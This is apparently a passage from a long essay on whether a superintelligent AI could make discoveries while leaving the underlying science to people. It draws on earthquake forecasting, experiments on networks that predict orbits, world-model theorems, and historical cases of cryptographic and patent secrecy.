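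It's probably too early to say that prediction is impossible, since two of these earthquakes may have had signs that the instruments missed. But instruments have recorded earthquakes for only about 150 years, and a fault may go several centuries or more between large ones, so an AI couldn't simply learn from past examples, as a flood model learns from thousands of rivers. To predict a large earthquake, a superintelligence would probably need a good theory of how faults fail, which is one of the main open questions in seismology. If such a theory showed that an earthquake's final size depends on details nobody can measure, even a superintelligence could only give probabilities.

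### What the sensors would show

Forecasting tsunamis needs the least new science. In deep water the wave travels at √(*gh*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *h* is the depth. At 4,000 metres that is about 700 km an hour, so a distant coast has hours to prepare. The AI would need seismometers to determine quickly how the fault moved, and pressure gauges on the sea floor to detect the wave. Volcanoes often show signs of rising magma before they erupt, such as small earthquakes, swelling ground and escaping gas. The AI could monitor these signs, much as scientists did before the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, when tens of thousands of people left in time.

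Forecasting earthquakes would require the most new equipment. Tripathy-Lang and Bohon point out that nearly all seismic observatories are on continents and islands, although the largest earthquakes usually start under the sea. An AI would need thousands of seismometers on the ocean floor, satellites to measure how the land bends, and instruments in deep boreholes to record stress and fluids close to the faults.

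Any competent geologist could learn a lot from the data. Seismologists use earthquake waves to map the Earth's interior, much as doctors use a CT scan, but gaps in ocean coverage leave parts of the map blurred. With better coverage, they might discover what the huge, strange regions at the bottom of the mantle are, and whether slow slip usually comes before a large earthquake. The AI would have provided only the measurements, so people could still do the interpreting, as Sykes did.

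### Alerts without the data

The AI could instead withhold the measurements and publish only alerts. If the Vela satellites had reported only whether a bomb had gone off, Klebesadel would have had no file of unexplained signals, and gamma-ray bursts would have remained undiscovered until another instrument detected them. Geologists could still use many years of earthquake alerts to map the narrow belts at the edges of the plates, but without the first movements at each station, nobody could have carried out the test of Wilson's idea. Engineers would also lose the records of shaking that they use to design safer buildings.

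This kind of secrecy would be hard to maintain, since anyone can put a seismometer in the ground and thousands of public ones already exist. But governments might stop paying for them if the AI's warnings were better. The Defense Department phased out its support for the standardized network in the late 1960s, and by 1977 three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The National Academies report recommended spending $860,000 a year to keep the network running. Publishing the AI's data would avoid most of this loss, as well as the general harms of withholding data.

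### L'Aquila

People may also fail to act on a warning that comes without reasons. In early 2009 many small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting earthquakes from radon gas, and one of his warnings, for the nearby town of Sulmona, had proved false. On 31 March the government's advisory commission on major risks met in L'Aquila. In a television interview just before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.1 killed 309 people.

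Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter and causing injury. They accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information, not of failing to predict the earthquake. Prosecutors said this had persuaded some residents to stay indoors that night instead of sleeping outside, as local people often did after tremors. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

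De Bernardinis gave a reason, but it was wrong. It would take a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.1. Small earthquakes make a large one somewhat more likely, though a swarm can raise the daily chance a hundredfold and still leave it below 1%. A seismologist could have corrected him because he had stated his reason, but nobody could have corrected an official who only passed on an AI's message that the city was safe.

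People act on unexplained alerts when doing so is easy. In Japan, people take cover when their phones sound, though few could explain how the system works. Leaving home for a week is much harder, so people would want to know how often the AI had been right. It could build a record fairly quickly, because about 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more strike worldwide each year. If it predicted most of them with few false alarms, many people would probably leave when it told them to, even without an explanation.

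The reasons behind a forecast would matter more when, as at L'Aquila, the chance of disaster is small but much higher than usual. A family with a weak old house might sensibly sleep in the car at odds that wouldn't justify emptying a hospital. To decide, they need the probability and some idea of which buildings are likely to fall, but not a theory of how faults break. An AI could give them the probability and the information about buildings, and still leave the theory to seismologists.

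## Predicting orbits without learning gravity

People and machines often do a task well without a theory of it, but it is hard to tell how much science a machine has learned in the process. Planetary orbits are a good test because physicists know which law the machine should find. Researchers have also proved theorems about what a capable system must contain, however it was built.

### Kepler and Newton

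Astronomers could predict the planets' positions long before anyone knew what moved them. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted them for well over a thousand years. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, the mathematician points out that Copernicus's system was simpler and closer to the truth but made worse predictions.

Johannes Kepler had decades of observations by Tycho Brahe, about ten times as precise as any before them. His first theory fitted the five regular solids, such as the cube, between the orbits of the six known planets, and it was off by about 10%. After years of trying other shapes, he found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. In 1619 he added a law relating a planet's year *T* to its average distance *a* from the Sun:

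*T*² = *ka*³

Here *k* is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year should be √(5.2³), or 11.9, times as long as ours, and it is.

Kepler couldn't explain his laws, but Isaac Newton did in 1687. A planet that circles the Sun at a distance *r* in a time *T* accelerates towards it at 4π²*r*/*T*². By Kepler's third law, *T*² = *kr*³, where *k* is a constant, so the acceleration is 4π²/(*kr*²) and the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. Newton could then apply the same law to things that Kepler's laws don't cover. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate towards the Earth 1/3,600 as fast, and its orbit shows that it does.

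Tao also gives an example of a pattern that had no law behind it. The astronomer Johann Bode championed a simple formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. Astronomers later discovered Uranus and Ceres, the first asteroid, at distances that fit the formula. Then they found Neptune, which is 30.1 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, not 38.8 times as the formula predicted. Until then, nobody could have told from the formula's successes that it was a fluke.

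### A network in Kepler's place

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned gravity. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 109 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. A transformer normally predicts the next word in a text, so the researchers divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and used the bins like words to represent positions. The network learned to predict which bins each planet would be in next.

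The model's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what you'd get by assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues then set the network a new task that should be easy for anything that had learned gravity, which was to predict the force on each planet. They first trained it on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger version with about 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's answers followed. Newton's law is

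*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all. Another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). As a control, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the test itself worked.

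The researchers also tried three chatbot models from 2025, which had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and ten true values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing values badly. AI has improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current models.

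An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks learn roughly as much about a system as their task requires. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

The orbit network may not have needed the law of gravity either. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse, and Newton's laws would not have improved on predictions made with Kepler's. Real planets do disturb one another's orbits. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet must be to explain the irregular motion of Uranus.

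### The better forecaster fitted ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. A network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Inside Vafa's trained network, they found only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity, because the force depends on distance.

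They therefore trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. What a network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) from a network given the last 100 positions, but could read the force only roughly (0.9). A network given only the last two positions let them read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse only roughly.

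Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's speed and direction, and gravity supplies the change:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

It also helped that every sun in this simulation had the same mass, since two positions don't reveal how heavy the sun is.

For orbits like those in the training data, the network that fitted ellipses made better predictions than the one that learned forces, because it used 100 positions and an error in any one mattered less. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the network that learned forces would work on orbits unlike any in its training data, but they didn't test this. Their suspicion fits with other evidence that the protein models ignored impossible changes to a protein and that the weather network couldn't forecast storms stronger than those it had trained on.

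### How another network yielded Newton's law

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did recover Newton's law of gravity from a neural network. They used 30 years of NASA data on the real motions of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, the network calculated a force from their relative position and two adjustable numbers, one for each body. The program made the force on the second body equal and opposite to the force on the first. It then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration.

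This design built in two of Newton's three laws of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration and that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Only the formula for the force was missing. Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas, favoring simple ones, and the best was Newton's law of gravity. The adjustable numbers matched the bodies' masses with an average error of about 9%. When the researchers replaced the force part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the next three years of orbits better than the network it came from.

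Lemos succeeded where Vafa failed partly because Lemos's network had a part that could only represent a force, and the researchers knew where to look for it. Vafa's network had no such part. The data also differed, because real moons respond to both their planet and the Sun, so an ellipse around a single body doesn't describe their orbits exactly. But Lemos's experiment needed people who already knew most of the physics. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires some prior knowledge, and they describe it as a tool for scientists, not a replacement for them.

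The orbit experiments show that an AI can make excellent predictions without finding a physical law, though it may well be able to find one if asked.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Some theorists have argued that any system that does its job well enough must contain a model of whatever it deals with. Conant and Ashby (1970) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator keeps something else within limits, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match part for part. If they are right, an AI that kept people healthy would have to be a model of the human body.

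The theorem is much weaker than that. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, explain that it only shows there is an optimal regulator that always responds to the same state in the same way. Such a regulator could even do the same thing in every state. By this standard, a doctor who gave every patient the same dose of a drug that works would be a model of the human body. John Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" Wentworth has ever seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that this definition of a model covers systems that don't use one.

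In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that does hold for every good regulator. An observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones, so we can't infer from the theorem whether a medical AI would need to know any biology.

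### Systems that adapt to change

Richens and Everitt proved a more useful theorem, that a system must have learned a causal model if it keeps doing well when conditions change. A causal model describes what affects what, and how strongly. A doctor can learn from correlations that two symptoms occur together, but needs a causal model to predict how treating one will affect the other.

In their example, a doctor who assesses patients' risk moves to a ward where everyone has had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment. To keep assessing risk well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need to know this too.

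The proof varies the conditions and finds the point where the system changes its decision. Suppose an AI labels patients as high or low risk and switches at a risk of 50%. We know that untreated patients have a risk of 80%. We tell the AI what share of the ward has been treated, but not which patients, and it switches from high to low when the share reaches half. If treated patients have a risk *x*, then 0.5*x* + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so *x* = 0.2. We can therefore infer from the AI's labels that the treatment cuts the risk from 80% to 20%.

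The theorem makes the strong assumption that the system does well after any change to any relevant variable, although a system that copes with fewer changes would probably still reveal part of the causal model. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome the system is judging, which includes weather forecasts and diagnoses but not treatments. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to decisions like treatments.

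### Agents with long plans

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems that act. A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings respond to events and actions. The term is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but Richens and colleagues give it an exact meaning, a list of the probabilities that each possible action, in each possible situation, will lead to each possible outcome.

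They proved that anyone can work out these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good enough at many goals with several steps. The error in each probability is limited by

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*P* is the true probability of an outcome, such as a drug bringing down a patient's fever by the next day, and *P̂* is the estimate of *P* inferred from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, where *n* is at least 2. Its failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's. For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent reaches it at least 72% of the time.

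The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, for a drug that works 70% of the time and for a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

| Steps (*n*) | Failure rate (δ) | Error when *P* = 70% | Error when *P* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 68 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.47 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.047 |

An agent that can carry out plans of about 100 steps must in effect know that the drug works between 63% and 77% of the time. But it needn't know that the side effect exists, since its estimate of the side effect's rate can be off by 0.47 percentage points, almost five times the true rate. To estimate that rate to within half its value, the agent would have to be able to carry out plans of about 8,900 steps.

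In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, both of which involve trying the same action 100 times in the same situation. The first goal requires the action to succeed at most *r* times, and the second requires it to succeed more than *r* times. A good agent picks whichever is likelier. If the action works 70% of the time, the agent will switch from the second goal to the first when *r* reaches about 70. Researchers can therefore estimate how often the action works from the value of *r* at which the agent switches.

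They also tested the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. The method's average error shrank with longer plans at about the rate the theorem suggests, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less capable agents and to agents that can't see everything around them.

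A second theorem in the 2025 paper matters at least as much for the proposal to leave science to people. It shows that even a perfect agent needs no world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. For example, a doctor who knows that one drug works more often than another can prescribe the better one without knowing whether the success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

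### A model doesn't have to be a theory

These theorems are compatible with what Vafa and colleagues found, because a world model in this sense needn't contain any laws. For one planet around a given sun, it could be a table that lists the next position for every pair of successive positions. With 7,000 bins on each axis, there are 49 million positions and about 2.4 quadrillion pairs, far too many for a person to read. Such a table could predict the planet's positions very well, but it would be useless for predicting the motion of the Moon or a falling apple.

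Richens and Everitt are more hopeful about understanding such systems. They argue that robust control always makes understanding possible, because people can extract an interpretable causal model from any system that controls something robustly. But people can interpret a causal model only if they understand its variables and there aren't too many of them. For example, they could hardly read a map of the body with a billion arrows, even if it were accurate.

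Even so, biologists would learn a great deal from it. Both extraction methods need only the agent's decisions, so they would work even on an AI whose internal workings were hidden. Biologists could likewise learn from a medical tool just by questioning it, but they would have to ask a huge number of strange hypothetical questions. Even the artificial world with 20 situations has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to find.

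The 2025 theorem doesn't strictly apply to medicine or climate. It assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, but a doctor can't bring back a patient who has died. A hospital that treats a long line of similar patients comes closer to meeting this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, which isn't true of the weather on a warming planet. In both fields, these theorems are a good guide to what a superintelligence would need to know, but not proof of it.

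### Forecasting the weather and curing any disease

A narrow forecaster, such as one that predicts next week's weather, takes no actions and pursues no long plans. It has to represent how weather usually develops, but these theorems don't require it to hold a theory of the atmosphere. If it must stay accurate after a dam goes up or the climate warms by three degrees, however, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that it needs at least part of a causal model.

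A system able to cure *any* disease would come close to meeting the conditions of both theorems. It would have to plan long courses of treatment and adapt to new viruses, new drugs and patients with several illnesses at once. It would therefore need an accurate model of how the human body responds to almost anything that affects health. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the causes of the outcome the system is judged on, so the system could still leave people to find out how birds navigate or how life began. But most of human physiology affects health in some disease.

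Under the theorems, that model could be an enormous table, but in practice it probably couldn't. If patients differed in just 100 yes-or-no traits, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, kinds of patient, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The AI would have to treat most patients by generalizing from others, which would require rules. Crude shortcuts might work for familiar diseases but, as with simulated trials, they could fail on new ones.

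### Many narrow systems

People could instead build thousands of narrow systems, each for one disease. Many would need very little biology. When choosing an antibiotic for an ordinary infection, the immediate result matters most, so a system could work from a ranking of drugs. Even a system that plans about ten steps ahead might have only a rough estimate of the odds, as the second row of the table shows.

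This would be harder with patients who have several diseases. The heart system and the kidney system would have to account for each other's drugs, or a coordinator would have to do so. The theorem about long plans depends only on what an agent does, not on how it is built, so it would apply to the whole group. Together the systems would encode a model of the body, even if no single one did.

A superintelligence would probably need the general model itself to design all the narrow systems. If the systems learned from clinical trials instead, nobody would need such a model, but patients would have to wait for the results, and some would get the worse treatment in each trial.

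With enough trials, narrow systems could probably treat many known diseases while leaving much of the biology to people. These systems would do worst with rare, slow or new diseases. If a deadly virus appeared next week, no narrow system would have been trained to treat it, and people would have good reason to turn to the general AI.

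## Secret cryptography and wartime patents

An AI that understood most of human physiology could keep that knowledge to itself and give people only the treatments. This is a form of compartmentalization, which means confining knowledge to one part of a system or organization and giving everyone else only what that part produces. The history of cryptography, the mathematics of secret messages, gives some idea of how well compartmentalization works. Governments have had strong reasons to hide cryptographic discoveries, and in a few cases we now know both when insiders made a discovery and when outsiders later made the same one.

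### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, such as a long random number. By the 1960s, Britain's armed forces needed so many keys that they had become hard to manage. James Ellis worked at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British agency that makes and breaks codes. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that nobody looked for a way to do without shared keys because it seemed obvious that none existed. If the recipient knows nothing that an eavesdropper doesn't, it's hard to see how only the recipient could read the message.

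Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report about a secure telephone. The listener adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper can't make out the speaker, then subtracts the noise, which the listener can do because they made it. So two people don't need a shared key if the recipient takes part in the encryption. In bed one night, Ellis proved within minutes that the same was possible for written messages. GCHQ circulated his proof internally in January 1970.

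Singh explains the idea with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Bob leaves unlocked padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Anyone can put a message in a box and lock it with one of the padlocks, but only Bob can open it. To do this with numbers, GCHQ needed a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Ellis, whose number theory was weak, couldn't find one, and neither could anyone else at GCHQ for over three years.

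In 1973 a mentor described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had just joined the agency. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports that he had the basis of a solution overnight. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product is very hard. Bob chooses two primes, *P* and *Q*, and publishes only their product, *N*. To send Bob a number *M*, Alice calculates

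*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so *N* is 15, and the message is 7. Then 7^15 is 4,747,561,509,943, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 15, so Alice sends 13. Bob uses the two primes to work out which powers of 13 he needs, here 13³ and 13 itself. The first leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the second leaves 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 with those remainders is 7. An eavesdropper who could split *N* into its primes could do the same, but for a product hundreds of digits long that was far beyond any computer of the time.

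A couple of months later, Cocks's colleague and childhood friend Malcolm Williamson produced a different scheme, and then a simpler one that lets two people create a shared key over an open line. They publicly agree on a number *x* and a large number *q*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends *x*^*a* mod *q*, and the other chooses a secret number *b* and sends *x*^*b* mod *q*. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret one. Both end up with *x*^(*ab*) mod *q*, while an eavesdropper has seen neither *a* nor *b*.

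Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of this work when they published a method almost identical to Williamson's simpler one in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. They also proposed public-key encryption, but wrote that building it was still largely an open problem. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT solved that problem in April 1977 with the method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, which he learned about from *Scientific American*.

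GCHQ told its allied agencies about Cocks's method but didn't use it, because the hardware would have been slow and expensive. It told the public nothing until December 1997, when Cocks was about to give a talk on a related subject and the agency expected awkward questions about who had thought of what. Ellis had died a few days before the announcement, according to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

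Outsiders independently made the same discovery as GCHQ within a few years, without knowing that anyone already had it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to leave discoveries to people, but the comparison is limited. GCHQ wasn't using its discovery, so there was nothing for outsiders to notice, whereas people would notice an AI's cures because they would be in every hospital.

Secrecy probably slowed GCHQ down as well. Ellis's problem went unsolved for more than three years until a number theorist solved it in one evening, and a published paper would have reached thousands of mathematicians. Outsiders also did more with the idea. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and Ellis's history describes nothing like them. When Ellis met Diffie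 in 1982, he told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

### A cipher with unexplained tables

GCHQ hid a whole discovery, but an organization can also publish a product and hide only the reasons behind its design. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the data from its cash machines. The US government adopted the resulting cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published it in full, including eight tables of numbers that do much of the scrambling. Neither IBM nor the government explained why the tables contained those numbers.

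Each table turns six binary digits into four. One of the unpublished rules was that changing any single input digit must change at least two output digits. In the fifth table, for example, 000000 becomes 0010 and 000001 becomes 1110, which differs in two places. A table has 192 pairs of inputs that differ in one digit, and two randomly chosen outputs have an 11 in 16 chance of differing in at least two. The chance that a random table follows the rule for all 192 pairs is therefore roughly (11/16)^192, or less than one in 10^30. A careful reader could therefore tell that somebody had chosen the numbers for a purpose without knowing what it was.

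The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had advised IBM, and many people feared that it had added a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let it read other people's messages. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated in 1978. Its findings were secret, but a public summary cleared the NSA of any improper involvement, according to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. People who distrusted the NSA had to rely on the committee's word because they couldn't see the evidence.

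*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the designers, explains that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack on ciphers. They chose the tables to resist it, which is almost the opposite of what was rumoured. After talks with the NSA, the team decided that publishing the rules for choosing the tables would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries.

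Outsiders worked out several of the rules from the tables, much as biologists worked back from rapamycin to its target. Outsiders also found the attack. Eli Biham and Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, began studying it in 1988 and applied it to DES in 1990. Coppersmith notes that Bert den Boer had published some of the ideas in 1988, and that Sean Murphy used the method against another cipher in 1990. In *DES S-box generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay (2016) describe IBM's method of generating the tables as a mystery, even with the rules published.

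The unexplained cipher did a lot for research. In *Standing the Test of Time*, Landau (2000) points out that it was the first cipher certified as secure by the NSA that academics could study, and that it helped create a community of public cryptographers. In the 1990s one of them, Mitsuru Matsui, found a second weakness that the designers had apparently missed. A superintelligence would presumably miss much less than IBM did, but if it kept its reasoning secret, nobody could check.

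### Constants that nobody could explain

Keeping no record can cause as much suspicion as keeping a secret. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published constants for elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer kind that the cryptographer Valsorda says now secures much of the web. The NSA had supplied arbitrary numbers called seeds. A public formula that nobody can practically reverse scrambled each seed, and the result determined the constants.

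Anyone could check that the constants came from the seeds, but not where the seeds came from. If the NSA had known of a weakness in certain curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. In 2019 Steve Weis filed a freedom-of-information request (in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*), and NIST replied that it had no documents on the subject. Jerry Solinas, who had reportedly produced the seeds at the NSA in 1997, died in early 2023. According to Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Solinas was rumoured to have made them from English sentences, and a $12,000 prize was offered for identifying the sentences.

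Nobody established that the seeds had an innocent origin until October 2026. A sentence or two of explanation in 2000 could have prevented years of suspicion. If an AI kept its reasons secret out of kindness, people would probably suspect it too, and clearing it might be just as hard.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Governments can also order inventors to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the effects of such orders in the United States during the Second World War. The patent office issued about 11,200 of them, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions such as radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. An inventor who received one couldn't get a patent or appeal, and needed permission to tell anyone about the invention. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. At the end of November 1945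 the office lifted almost all the orders at once, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross couldn't just compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen the important inventions for secrecy. Once public, those inventions received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as was typical for their field and year. But nearly all the secrecy orders ended at about the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later inventors, the 1940 inventions should have received fewer citations than the 1945 ones, relative to public inventions from the same field and year.

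Secrecy did reduce later invention, at least for inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any citations than those filed in 1940, and by one estimate they received about 65% more citations in total. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy and then released showed no such pattern, so secrecy itself was probably the cause. Patent examiners supplied most citations at the time, so a citation shows that someone made a related invention, but not that the inventor had read the earlier patent.

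The damage was mostly temporary. Inventions kept secret for longer led to fewer related patents three or four years after filing, but the gap later faded. Gross describes this gap as a lost generation of inventions. Companies with a large share of their applications under secrecy orders, however, were less likely to patent in the same fields until at least 1960, especially if they were small and had no government contracts.

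Secrecy did slow the spread of ideas, however. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. The words from secret patents didn't spread unusually fast in other patents or in books until 1945, and then their use jumped. Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from ordinary ones. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two.

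A restrained superintelligence would keep only its own findings secret, so no company would lose a patent, but later inventors would lose the chance to build on those findings. Patients might not notice, because the AI would do the follow-up work in medicine itself. But knowledge of how cells grow could also lead to better crops or new materials, and if the AI weren't permitted to work on those, people would have to wait until someone rediscovered the biology.

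### Two companies with the same kind of secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newest standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

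The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave AI cryptography research to small, tightly defined teams that work closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The New York Times reported a request to suspend the research, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the companies appear to be continuing it.

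Two companies found weaknesses separately. They haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same, but if they were, neither company had the secret to itself for more than a few months. The table compares this with the older cases.

| Discovery | Insiders had it | Others found it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
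| Attack that shaped DES | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | About 15 years |
| Weaknesses announced in December 2026 | "Recent months" | "Recent months" | Months, if they are the same |

The table includes only secrets that came out, so it understates how long secrets last. Gross mentions two wartime patent applications on cryptography that stayed secret until 2000, and there may be discoveries from the 1970s that nobody outside governments has made yet. Still, the gaps are plausibly getting shorter. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1973, whereas several companies now have models of similar ability and test them on similar problems. Google too had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress, according to a Turkish account of an Axios report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*.

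A single superintelligence could keep a biological secret until people solved the problem themselves, as the proposal requires. If there were several, all of them would have to keep the secret, since any one could reveal it by publishing. Spies could also reveal it. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that security at OpenAI and Anthropic can withstand ordinary hackers but not foreign states.

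The announcement also revealed to other researchers that the weaknesses exist and are mathematical, which may encourage them to look. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because people need a reason to replace the old cryptography. An AI that told doctors to stop using a drug would have a similar problem.

### Would withholding be acceptable in medicine?

Ellis defends secrecy by arguing that cryptography is an unusual science. Most discoveries gain value when others learn of them, but a cipher is most valuable when opponents know as little as possible about it. Anthropic applied much the same distinction in July 2026 when it published two other cryptographic results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, noting that they didn't affect any system in use.

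This reasoning rarely applies to medicine. A cure for heart disease is just as effective when everyone knows how it works. Some biology is an exception because it is dual-use, meaning it could also help someone cause harm, and an AI might reasonably keep that part secret. Withholding the rest so that people can have the pleasure of discovery needs a different justification, which has to weigh that pleasure against possible injuries.

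In medicine, leaving results unpublished can put patients at risk. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, on about 95 people who had just had heart attacks. Nine of those who took it died, compared with one of those who took a placebo. The researchers thought the difference was due to chance. The manufacturer then dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the researchers didn't publish the trial until 1993. By then doctors had given similar drugs to many heart patients, and a large trial in 1989 had shown that two of these drugs raised the death rate. If the lorcainide trial had been published promptly, doctors might have learned of the danger years earlier.

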